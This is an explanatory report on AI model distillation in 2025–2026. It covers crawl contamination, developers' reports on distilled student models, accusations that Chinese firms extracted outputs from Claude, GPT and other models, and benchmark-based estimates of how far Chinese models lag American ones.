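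DeepSeek also told the paper's referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The company did not publish its training data, so outsiders can't check either statement.

Answers in the crawl could have helped R1 even if DeepSeek never queried a rival's model. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that reinforcement learning requires a base model that sometimes guesses right, and that V3-Base was already good at this. If crawled solutions raised a model's chance of solving a hard problem from 0.1% to 1% per attempt, for example, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts would rise from 6% to 47%, so training would much more often have a correct answer to reward. How much V3-Base gained this way is unknown.

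### Models that name the wrong maker

Some models name another company as their developer, which users often take as evidence of copying. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 models and found such identity confusion in seven. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and gave a user a link to OpenAI's developer pages. iFlytek blamed widely used datasets that contain such links.

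Li, Zhuang and colleagues compared the models' outputs and found that the confused models wrote differently from the models they named. They concluded that the false names were hallucinations, not signs of copying. Their comparison is good evidence that the confused models weren't rivals' models under new names. It is much weaker evidence against distillation, because a student with its own base model can learn from a teacher's answers and still write differently. Calling a false name a hallucination also doesn't explain where the name came from.

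Crawled text is one plausible reason a model misidentifies itself. A base model trained on many pages where an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT may do the same, unless later training teaches it another name. The study also cites Google's Gemini-Pro, which claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. Google had no obvious reason to distil Wenxin, so Chinese web text seems a likelier explanation than distillation.

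A model that names itself correctly may still have been deliberately trained on another model's answers, since a developer can remove the teacher's name with a simple text search. Giving the same wrong name in almost every language and conversation is stronger evidence of deliberate distillation than naming a different company each time. However, training on a web crawl could also make a model give the same wrong name consistently if one assistant's text were far more common in the crawl than any other's.

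### Claims of clean training data

Microsoft says it trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, without distillation from other companies' models. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the training data as "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade". Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), adds that the company used no synthetic text in pretraining and made "an effort to avoid and remove AI-generated content" from the data it collected. The model then began reinforcement learning "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces". The finished model scored 97.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

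Microsoft can know whether its own staff trained the model on a rival's answers, but confirming that none of the 30 trillion pretraining tokens came from a model is much harder. If 24% of the pages in a crawl contain model-written text and a filter catches 72.5% of them, about 8% of the remaining pages still contain it. A filter that misses 2% would leave it in 0.6% of the remaining pages. Those pages would hold nearly 190 billion tokens if the whole training set came from such a crawl and all pages were equally long. Microsoft's figure is probably lower, because it also used books, academic papers and other sources.

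The claim about reasoning traces is the most doubtful. By 2026, such traces were widespread online, and a detector trained on articles and essays may not recognise them. Microsoft AI did exclude open training datasets from pretraining, which removed one obvious source. The model may well have learned most of its reasoning through reinforcement learning, but a few traces in the crawl could have made that training easier to start.

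### Pretraining with different amounts of model-written text

Controlled experiments can measure what model-written text adds to pretraining. In the following two studies, models wrote the text specifically for training, so it differs from the model-written pages that a web crawl happens to collect.

*It's All Training* (2026) compares three models with 600 million parameters that differ only in their pretraining data. One trained on SYNTH, a fully synthetic collection, another on English Wikipedia, repeated about 17 times, and the third on educational PDFs. The Wikipedia and PDF models couldn't give valid multiple-choice answers until they had trained on an extra 100 million tokens of conversations and questions. Even then, the SYNTH model led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended tasks.

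The SYNTH model learned to follow instructions during pretraining because its training text contained examples. Crawled chatbot answers could teach a base model similar habits. But the experiment compares a collection designed to teach these skills with human text that wasn't, so it doesn't show what a 10% or 25% share of ordinary model-written pages would do.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a 2025 study of about 600 training runs, also varies the mixture. Its models have up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, synthetic text or both. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote all the synthetic text, either by rephrasing web pages or by writing textbook chapters. This design can separate the effect of the synthetic share from the effects of model size and amount of data. Model-written text on the web, however, comes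 from many models, some of them far stronger, and people have chosen which answers to publish.

A closer test would train identical models on three versions of a recent crawl. One would keep the model-written pages, another would remove them, and a third would replace them with human-written pages of the same length and subject. Comparing the trained models would show how much the model-written pages affect reasoning, style and the name a model gives itself.

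### Telling accidental from deliberate distillation

Such an experiment would also provide a baseline for judging accusations of copying. If a suspected student resembled a rival's model no more than models trained on an ordinary web crawl do, the resemblance would be weak evidence of deliberate distillation.

Timing could provide stronger evidence, because a student can't have picked up a rival's distinctive habits from a crawl that ended before the rival's model was available. Text that never appeared on the web would be even stronger evidence. For example, a company could give suspicious accounts answers with unusual but harmless details, then test whether a later model reproduces them. Account and traffic records can also reveal the collection of a model's outputs, such as through the large networks of accounts that Anthropic described in accusations reported by Fortune (2026).

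To show that a model's answers entered a training set, investigators would need the developer's data records, including the source and download date of each document. Even these might not show whether the developer used the answers knowingly, because it could have bought supposedly human-written examples from a supplier who had secretly used a rival's model.

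## What developers report about their own distilled models

AI companies can test distillation on a scale that few outside researchers can afford, and some publish technical reports on the results. These reports are weaker evidence than controlled experiments because the developer usually combines several training methods, chooses the benchmarks, and rarely trains a second model without the teacher. The most useful reports give the teacher's scores next to the student's or include a control run.

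### The students of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six small students. It had fine-tuned the students on 800,000 curated samples from R1 and had not applied reinforcement learning to them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists these single-sample accuracies for R1 and the four students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
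|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

As the students get smaller, AIME scores fall by the most points, while scores on MATH-500, the easier mathematics test, hardly fall until the smallest student. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Counting only the points above that, the largest of these students keeps 80% of the teacher's GPQA score and the smallest keeps 19%. On AIME, they keep 91% and 36%. Performance on graduate-level science, which depends more on stored facts, therefore falls faster than performance on competition mathematics. But the students differ in more than size. The 7-billion-parameter one started from a version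 of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, which probably helped its mathematics more than its science.

None of the six students matched R1's single-answer score on any of the five tests that DeepSeek reports. With a majority vote over 64 samples, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 83.3% on AIME 2024, above R1's single-answer score. R1 scored 86.7% with majority voting.

Alibaba's Qwen team later published a wider set of scores for the 32-billion-parameter student in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). On AIME 2025, the student scored 49.6% and R1 scored 70.0%, a gap of 20 points, compared with 7 on the 2024 contest. The 2025 contest took place after both models were released, so neither can have trained on its problems. The student was also far behind on LiveBench, a broad collection of questions (45.6 to 71.6), and at following instructions in eight languages (31.3 to 67.7). Alibaba competes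 with DeepSeek, and the 14-billion-parameter student beat the larger one on LiveBench, so something other than ability, such as badly formatted answers, may have lowered some scores. Even so, the benchmarks DeepSeek chose seem to make its students look closer to R1 than they are.

DeepSeek also ran a control that most reports lack, training Qwen2.5-32B-Base, the starting point of its 32-billion-parameter student, by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the distilled student's 72.6% and 62.1%. Even with a majority vote over 64 samples, it reached only 60.0% on AIME. In earlier attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models' answers became repetitive as they grew longer.

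This comparison leaves out the cost of training R1 and covers only one reinforcement learning recipe. QwQ-32B, a later Alibaba reasoning model of the same size, scored 79.5% on AIME 2024, higher than both of DeepSeek's versions. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is effective and cheap, but further progress may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Phi-4 and GPT-4o

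In December 2024, Microsoft made an early claim that a student model had surpassed its teacher. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose teacher was OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate science | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH, competition problems | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 84.8 | 88.1 |
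| HumanEval, programming | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 led on GPQA and MATH and trailed on the other 11 benchmarks in the full comparison. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the lead in mathematics, because Phi-4 also outscored much larger models on competitions held after Microsoft collected its training data.

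The gap on SimpleQA is due partly to model size and partly to training data. In a test run, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text scored 12.1 points higher than Phi-4's predecessor on programming but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Microsoft therefore trained Phi-4 on a mix of 15% ordinary web pages, 15% rewritten web pages, 40% other synthetic text, and 30% code, books and academic material.

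Much of the information used to train Phi-4 came from sources other than GPT-4o. Abdin and colleagues collected tens of millions of problems and solutions from websites and existing datasets, and found human-written questions substantially more useful than synthetic ones. When a question had no accurate solution, they generated several and took a majority vote. They ran synthetic programs against tests. For questions with known answers, they looked for "pivotal tokens", single tokens that sharply change the chance of reaching the right answer, and trained Phi-4 to prefer the helpful ones. They then used GPT-4o to judge pairs of answers from GPT-4o itself, an older GPT-4 model and Phi-4, which produced about 850,000 more training examples.

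Phi-4 is a case of filtered distillation with many additions, and no control run separates their effects. The majority vote also used extra inference compute to produce the training data, while the comparison with GPT-4o uses single answers. Phi-4's lead of about six points on each of the two tests might have disappeared if GPT-4o had also answered by majority vote.

### A distillation chain in Qwen3

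Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 family contains a short distillation chain. QwQ-32B generated solutions to problems with known answers. The Qwen team discarded solutions with wrong answers, obvious guesswork or heavy repetition, and trained its two largest new models on a small selection of the rest. After further training, including reinforcement learning, the team used these two models as teachers for six smaller ones, which it trained first to imitate the teachers' answers and then with on-policy distillation.

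| Model | Place in the chain | AIME 2025 | GPQA | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | First teacher | 69.5 | 65.6 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Student, then teacher | 81.5 | 71.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Student, then teacher | 72.9 | 68.4 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Last student | 67.3 | 62.0 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Last student | 65.6 | 55.9 | 81.0 |

The middle generation outscored QwQ on all three tests, but it had new base models and a check on its answers. On AIME 2024, 170 steps of reinforcement learning raised the largest model's score from 70.1% to 85.1%.

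On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, even the 4-billion-parameter student narrowly beat the largest model. This doesn't show that the student surpassed its teacher, because Alibaba names both large models as teachers without saying which students each one taught. The other large model scored 88.8, higher than either student in the table.

Alibaba says that distilling a small model takes about a tenth of the GPU-hours of the full training process. The GPU-hour comparison that Thinking Machines Lab quotes is a useful control, because the on-policy distillation and the reinforcement learning both started from the same 8-billion-parameter student. But that student had already been trained to imitate its teachers' answers, so a teacher influenced both runs. *Qwen3 Technical Report* also says that distillation raised the share of problems that small models solved at least once in 64 attempts.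 This suggests that distillation widened the range of problems they could solve, as well as helping them solve the ones they already could more often.

### Merging specialist teachers

In 2026, several developers trained a separate specialist for each field and then merged the specialists into one student by on-policy distillation. The mathematics specialist, for example, grades the student's answers to mathematics problems. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) explains that this method is appealing because using reinforcement learning to train one model on all fields at once can cause conflicting updates, while training it on one field after another can make the result depend on the order.

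A merged student can be better overall than each of its teachers without surpassing any teacher in that teacher's own field. Suppose a mathematics specialist scores 90% in mathematics and 50% in programming, while a programming specialist scores 60% and 80%. Each specialist averages 70%, but a student that scores 88% and 78% averages 83%. This resembles the skill selection that Abreu and colleagues studied, except that the developer decides which teacher the student follows.

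*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, compares a merged student with its best teacher on each of 12 benchmarks. On five of them, the "best teacher" was the student itself before merging. The table shows the other seven.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025, mathematics | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
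| LiveCodeBench, programming | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench, using tools for customers | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom version | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp, web research | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student beat its teacher on five of these seven tests, but each time by less than two points, which could easily be chance. On web research, it closed only about a third of the gap, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2 during merging. These results contradict Xiaomi's statement that merging preserves the best teacher's performance in every field. On the other six tests in the table, though, the student beat its best teacher or came within a point of it, which is useful even if the small leads are due to chance.

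The teachers weren't the only source of the student's gains either. By default, Xiaomi adds a reward for the final result to the teacher's grade for each token:

$$A_t=\log p(y_t)-\log q(y_t)+\alpha R.$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the whole answer, and $\alpha$ is its weight. If the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly, the first two terms cancel for every token. The reward can still push the student further, so the teacher's distribution is no longer the target. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the later MiMo-V2.5 adds the same reward term so that no single teacher limits the student. It also uses a frozen copy of the student as an extra teacher to limit unwanted changes. Yang and colleagues used reward extrapolation instead and got similarly small leads over specialist teachers.

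*Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists without the outcome reward. Developers could measure how much of a lead like MiMo's comes from the teachers by training the same student with and without this reward and comparing both versions with the specialists.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a merger of more than ten specialists. DeepSeek fine-tuned each on its own field and then applied reinforcement learning, with separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning. The merger replaced a stage in which the company had previously trained one model on mixed tasks by reinforcement learning. The student minimises

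$$\sum_i w_i\,D(q\,\|\,p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$-th specialist and $w_i$ its weight. DeepSeek compares the full probabilities at every token because, in its account, grading only the sampled tokens gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable. The developers of Motif 3 graded only the sampled tokens, although their software could use full probabilities.

DeepSeek says that merging largely avoids the losses common with older methods. But its main results compare the finished models with competing models and with each other, not with the specialists, so they don't show whether the student matched its teachers. They do show how much inference compute can affect scores. On a 2026 mathematics competition, the larger V4 model scored 31.7% without written reasoning and 95.2% at its highest setting. Even a modest difference in how long the teacher and student reason could outweigh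 leads like those in Xiaomi's table.

The practice has spread to models of very different sizes. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging just two teachers, one for reasoning and tool use and one for helpfulness and safety. MNN-Pocket has only 0.3 billion parameters but learned from four specialists. Its developers then stored its parameters with fewer bits and used self-distillation, a further step in the chain, to recover the lost quality.

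### Olmo 3 and small commercial models

Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, combines distillation with other improvements. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on the contribution of distillation, because other parts of the training may have helped. Even that bound may be unreliable, because the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation if the competing models also learned from teachers, as Qwen3's smaller models did.

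Outsiders have to infer even the size of OpenAI's "mini" models. Based on their speed, Epoch AI judges that they could plausibly have several times fewer parameters than their teachers. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But people can miss errors when they vote, as they did with the ChatGPT imitations of 2023, and Epoch AI notes that mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, often those that need a lot of factual recall. It also warns that developers may optimise distilled models for particular benchmarks. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of abilities.

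## Records of developers training on rivals' models

Developers also train on competitors' models, but they rarely report doing so without permission. Most of the public record comes from US officials and from American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying them. Chinese research papers and a few American admissions add first-hand accounts.

### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using its Claude models to train their own. It counted over 16 million exchanges (presumably one request and one reply each) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it bars customers everywhere from training competing models on Claude's answers without permission.

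In June 2026, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab. The campaign used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that the requests concentrated on software engineering and agentic reasoning (multi-step work with tools).

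| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, coordinating tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

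Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax therefore seems to have had a data collection system that it could quickly switch to a better teacher.

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but it used Claude as a teacher in different ways. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which gave it scores it could use as rewards in reinforcement learning rather than text to imitate. It also had Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind completed answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, similar reasoning, written towards a known answer, made students worse, so these reconstructions may have been less useful than Claude's original reasoning would have been.

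*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, gives a headline figure of at least 44.8 million exchanges but notes that the four companies' figures add up to 45.35 million. The difference comes from rounding. The three February figures add up to 16.55 million, which Anthropic gave as "over 16 million", and adding the fourth company's 28.8 million to 16 million gives 44.8 million. All the figures are lower bounds, so both totals can be correct.

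### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic had to link separate accounts to one another and then to a company. The accounts in DeepSeek's campaign shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. Metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. Anthropic also used network addresses and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

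Anthropic inferred the purpose of the requests from their pattern. A single request for a data analysis looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. A company testing a model on a large benchmark could produce similar traffic, though it would have less reason to use fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it hasn't published the underlying records, and SCSP treats the counts as unverified allegations. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues that their conduct strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Reports from other developers provide some support. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions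 and systematically collected its models' outputs. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but did not name the company behind it.

### The US government's accusations

In April 2026, the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation, and White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios questioned whether the resulting models' abilities would last (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

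A more specific accusation followed Moonshot's release of its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. Within days, Kratsios wrote on social media that the company had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build it, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Kratsios said the government had information indicating this, Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that Chinese companies could face sanctions. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

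On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published the most detailed official account in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies repeated the accusation about Kimi K3 and added that Moonshot had trained its earlier Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. They also accused Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

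Parts of the agencies' account are hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of the twelve came out after R1, which was released in January 2025. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, although the agencies say the distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025. They may have meant updated versions of DeepSeek's models, but they name only R1 and V3.

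The list for Moonshot has problems too. It names Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, although the second is a nickname for the first. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed unauthorised access to use it. These problems are a reason not to rely on any single entry, but they don't refute the main accusation.

The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy because of the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a large collection effort can still supply a small part of a model's training. SecureWorld notes in *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the agencies' statement that the Chinese government was "likely" aware is also an inference. The statement does not amount to an accusation that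 the government directed the campaigns.

The advisory is also not fully independent of the companies' own reports. It includes MiniMax's switch within 24 hours, which Anthropic had described in February. OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supported the investigation, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

### From exchanges to training data

Even if the counts are accurate, they measure how many requests a company made, not what it trained on. Some requests may have been unrelated to training. The US agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software development. Agentic coding can also take many exchanges per task. If each task took 50 exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million would cover 260,000 tasks, and a developer that filters its data would keep only some of them.

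Estimates in tokens give a better idea of the possible size of a training set. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI. He estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens.

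CNAS argues that the collected text, even divided among the three companies, would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times as much as R1 used. But DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges. At Lambert's rate, its 150,000 exchanges would contain between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 data. The comparison is therefore much more informative about MiniMax than about DeepSeek, which built R1.

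The number of tokens is a poor guide to what a student learns, since the s1 student improved greatly with only 1,000 examples. Learning also depends on the base model, the questions and the filter, none of which appear in a teacher's traffic records.

The direct way to measure the effect would be to train the same Chinese base model twice, with and without the collected data. As CNAS points out, outside analysts have neither the base model nor the data, and the two training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues instead that the campaigns must have been worthwhile, because capable companies in a highly competitive market wouldn't otherwise have invested in them. The investment is good evidence that the companies expected a benefit, but weak evidence of how large it was, since access to a teacher may cost far less than training a frontier model.

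Future counts could be even harder to interpret. The US agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so a company could collect millions of exchanges and end up with poor training data. The Next Web warns in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that ordinary customers suspected of distilling would also get worse answers without knowing it.

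### Projects described in Chinese documents

Chinese developers' own documents contain some information missing from traffic records. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). According to these documents, using US models to train Chinese ones began in academic experiments and spread to industry, where companies now build software to automate the practice and employ specialists to prepare the training material.

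In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1. They translated these with GPT-4o mini, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The 5,000 answers amount to about one for every 3,200 exchanges in Anthropic's February total, so a developer doesn't need millions of requests to run a serious experiment. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

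Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process in April 2025. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and trained smaller Qwen models on them, which is a form of filtered distillation. The paper concerns small models and one type of task, so it can't confirm Anthropic's much larger 2026 accusation against Alibaba.

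A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be reused. A company with few advanced chips can buy the answer to a difficult question once, keep it if it's useful, and train several models on it. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through Chinese industry, but don't tell companies to distil American models.

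### Denials and defences

China's commerce ministry rejected the US accusations on 27 July 2026 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis, and that US officials had ignored the short time between the releases of American and Chinese frontier models.

If a Chinese model comes out soon after a new American one, the short interval between their releases makes it unlikely that the American model played much part in the Chinese model's early training. The interval is weaker evidence against a role in the final stages. DeepSeek trained its R1 students on 800,000 samples, and a company could collect that many answers in 30 hours at the average pace of the alleged Alibaba campaign, about 640,000 exchanges a day. Fine-tuning can also be fast, and the s1 student's took 26 minutes.

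None of the six companies named in September responded to The Next Web's requests for comment, though a spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. DeepSeek had already denied intentionally training V3 on synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*.

When US officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts called distillation a standard technique, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. This doesn't contradict the ministry's denial, since a government can reject a particular accusation and still consider the technique legitimate.

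Several American companies share part of that view. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. Kratsios also distinguishes legitimate distillation from covert campaigns. The dispute is therefore mostly about permission and deception. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

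### Borrowing by American developers

American developers also learn from one another's models. During his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models, TechRound reported. He added that AI companies generally distil one another's models. His testimony about xAI is a direct admission by the head of the company, but it leaves open which models xAI used and how much they contributed. He also described using other AIs to "validate" one's own, which could mean testing a model without training it on their answers.

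The Chinese commerce ministry claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, without naming any. At least one clear case is Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. The lab pretrained Inkling independently but began the fine-tuning with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. weijinresearch's *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* also lists Kimi K2.5 among the open models that supplied this data. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 for others to download and build on, so Thinking Machines Lab didn't need covert access.

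Inkling also surpassed this teacher, Kimi K2.5, on 16 of the 19 ability tests with scores for both models in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Some of the leads are tiny, but on a test of computer tasks Inkling scored 63.8% to Kimi K2.5's 51.3%. Thinking Machines Lab used the teacher's data only to start the fine-tuning, so Inkling's own pretraining and later training probably account for much of its lead.

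Inkling may also be part of a distillation chain that runs from the United States to China and back. If the US agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o's answers, and Kimi K2.5 retained some of what Kimi K2 had learned, then Inkling may have learned indirectly from an OpenAI model. CNAS describes a similar route within China, where one company's open model can pass on what it learned from an American teacher to developers that never queried that teacher.

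## How much of the gap between developers distillation explains

In 2026 the best Chinese and open models were between six weeks and eight months behind the best American ones, depending on who measured. Nobody has measured how far behind they would have been without distillation, so it is unclear how much of their progress comes from it.

### Measured lags

To measure a lag, an analyst takes a model's score at its release and looks up when the best American model first scored about as high. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. By that index, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

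The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), treats models like students taking an exam. It gives each model an ability $\theta_i$ and each task a difficulty $\delta_j$, chosen so that the probabilities of success

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

fit the results as closely as possible. On the scale CAISI publishes, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

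Two independent analysts measured Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) used Epoch AI's index and one from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time, and also covered the newest models.

| Model | Measured by | Lag at release |
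|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, with the Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, with Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Raschka | 3.1 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Raschka | 2.1 months |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Raschka | 5.7 months |

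The estimates for Kimi K3 differ mostly because the indexes reward different abilities. As scaling01 points out, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the first Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. Epoch AI's index accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark and includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which Kimi K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

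Some of the difference is rounding, because new models come out weeks apart. Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the older model and 4.4 months from the newer one. The starting date matters too. Raschka counts from the day the weights become public, which can be later than the announcement. A lag also grows until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

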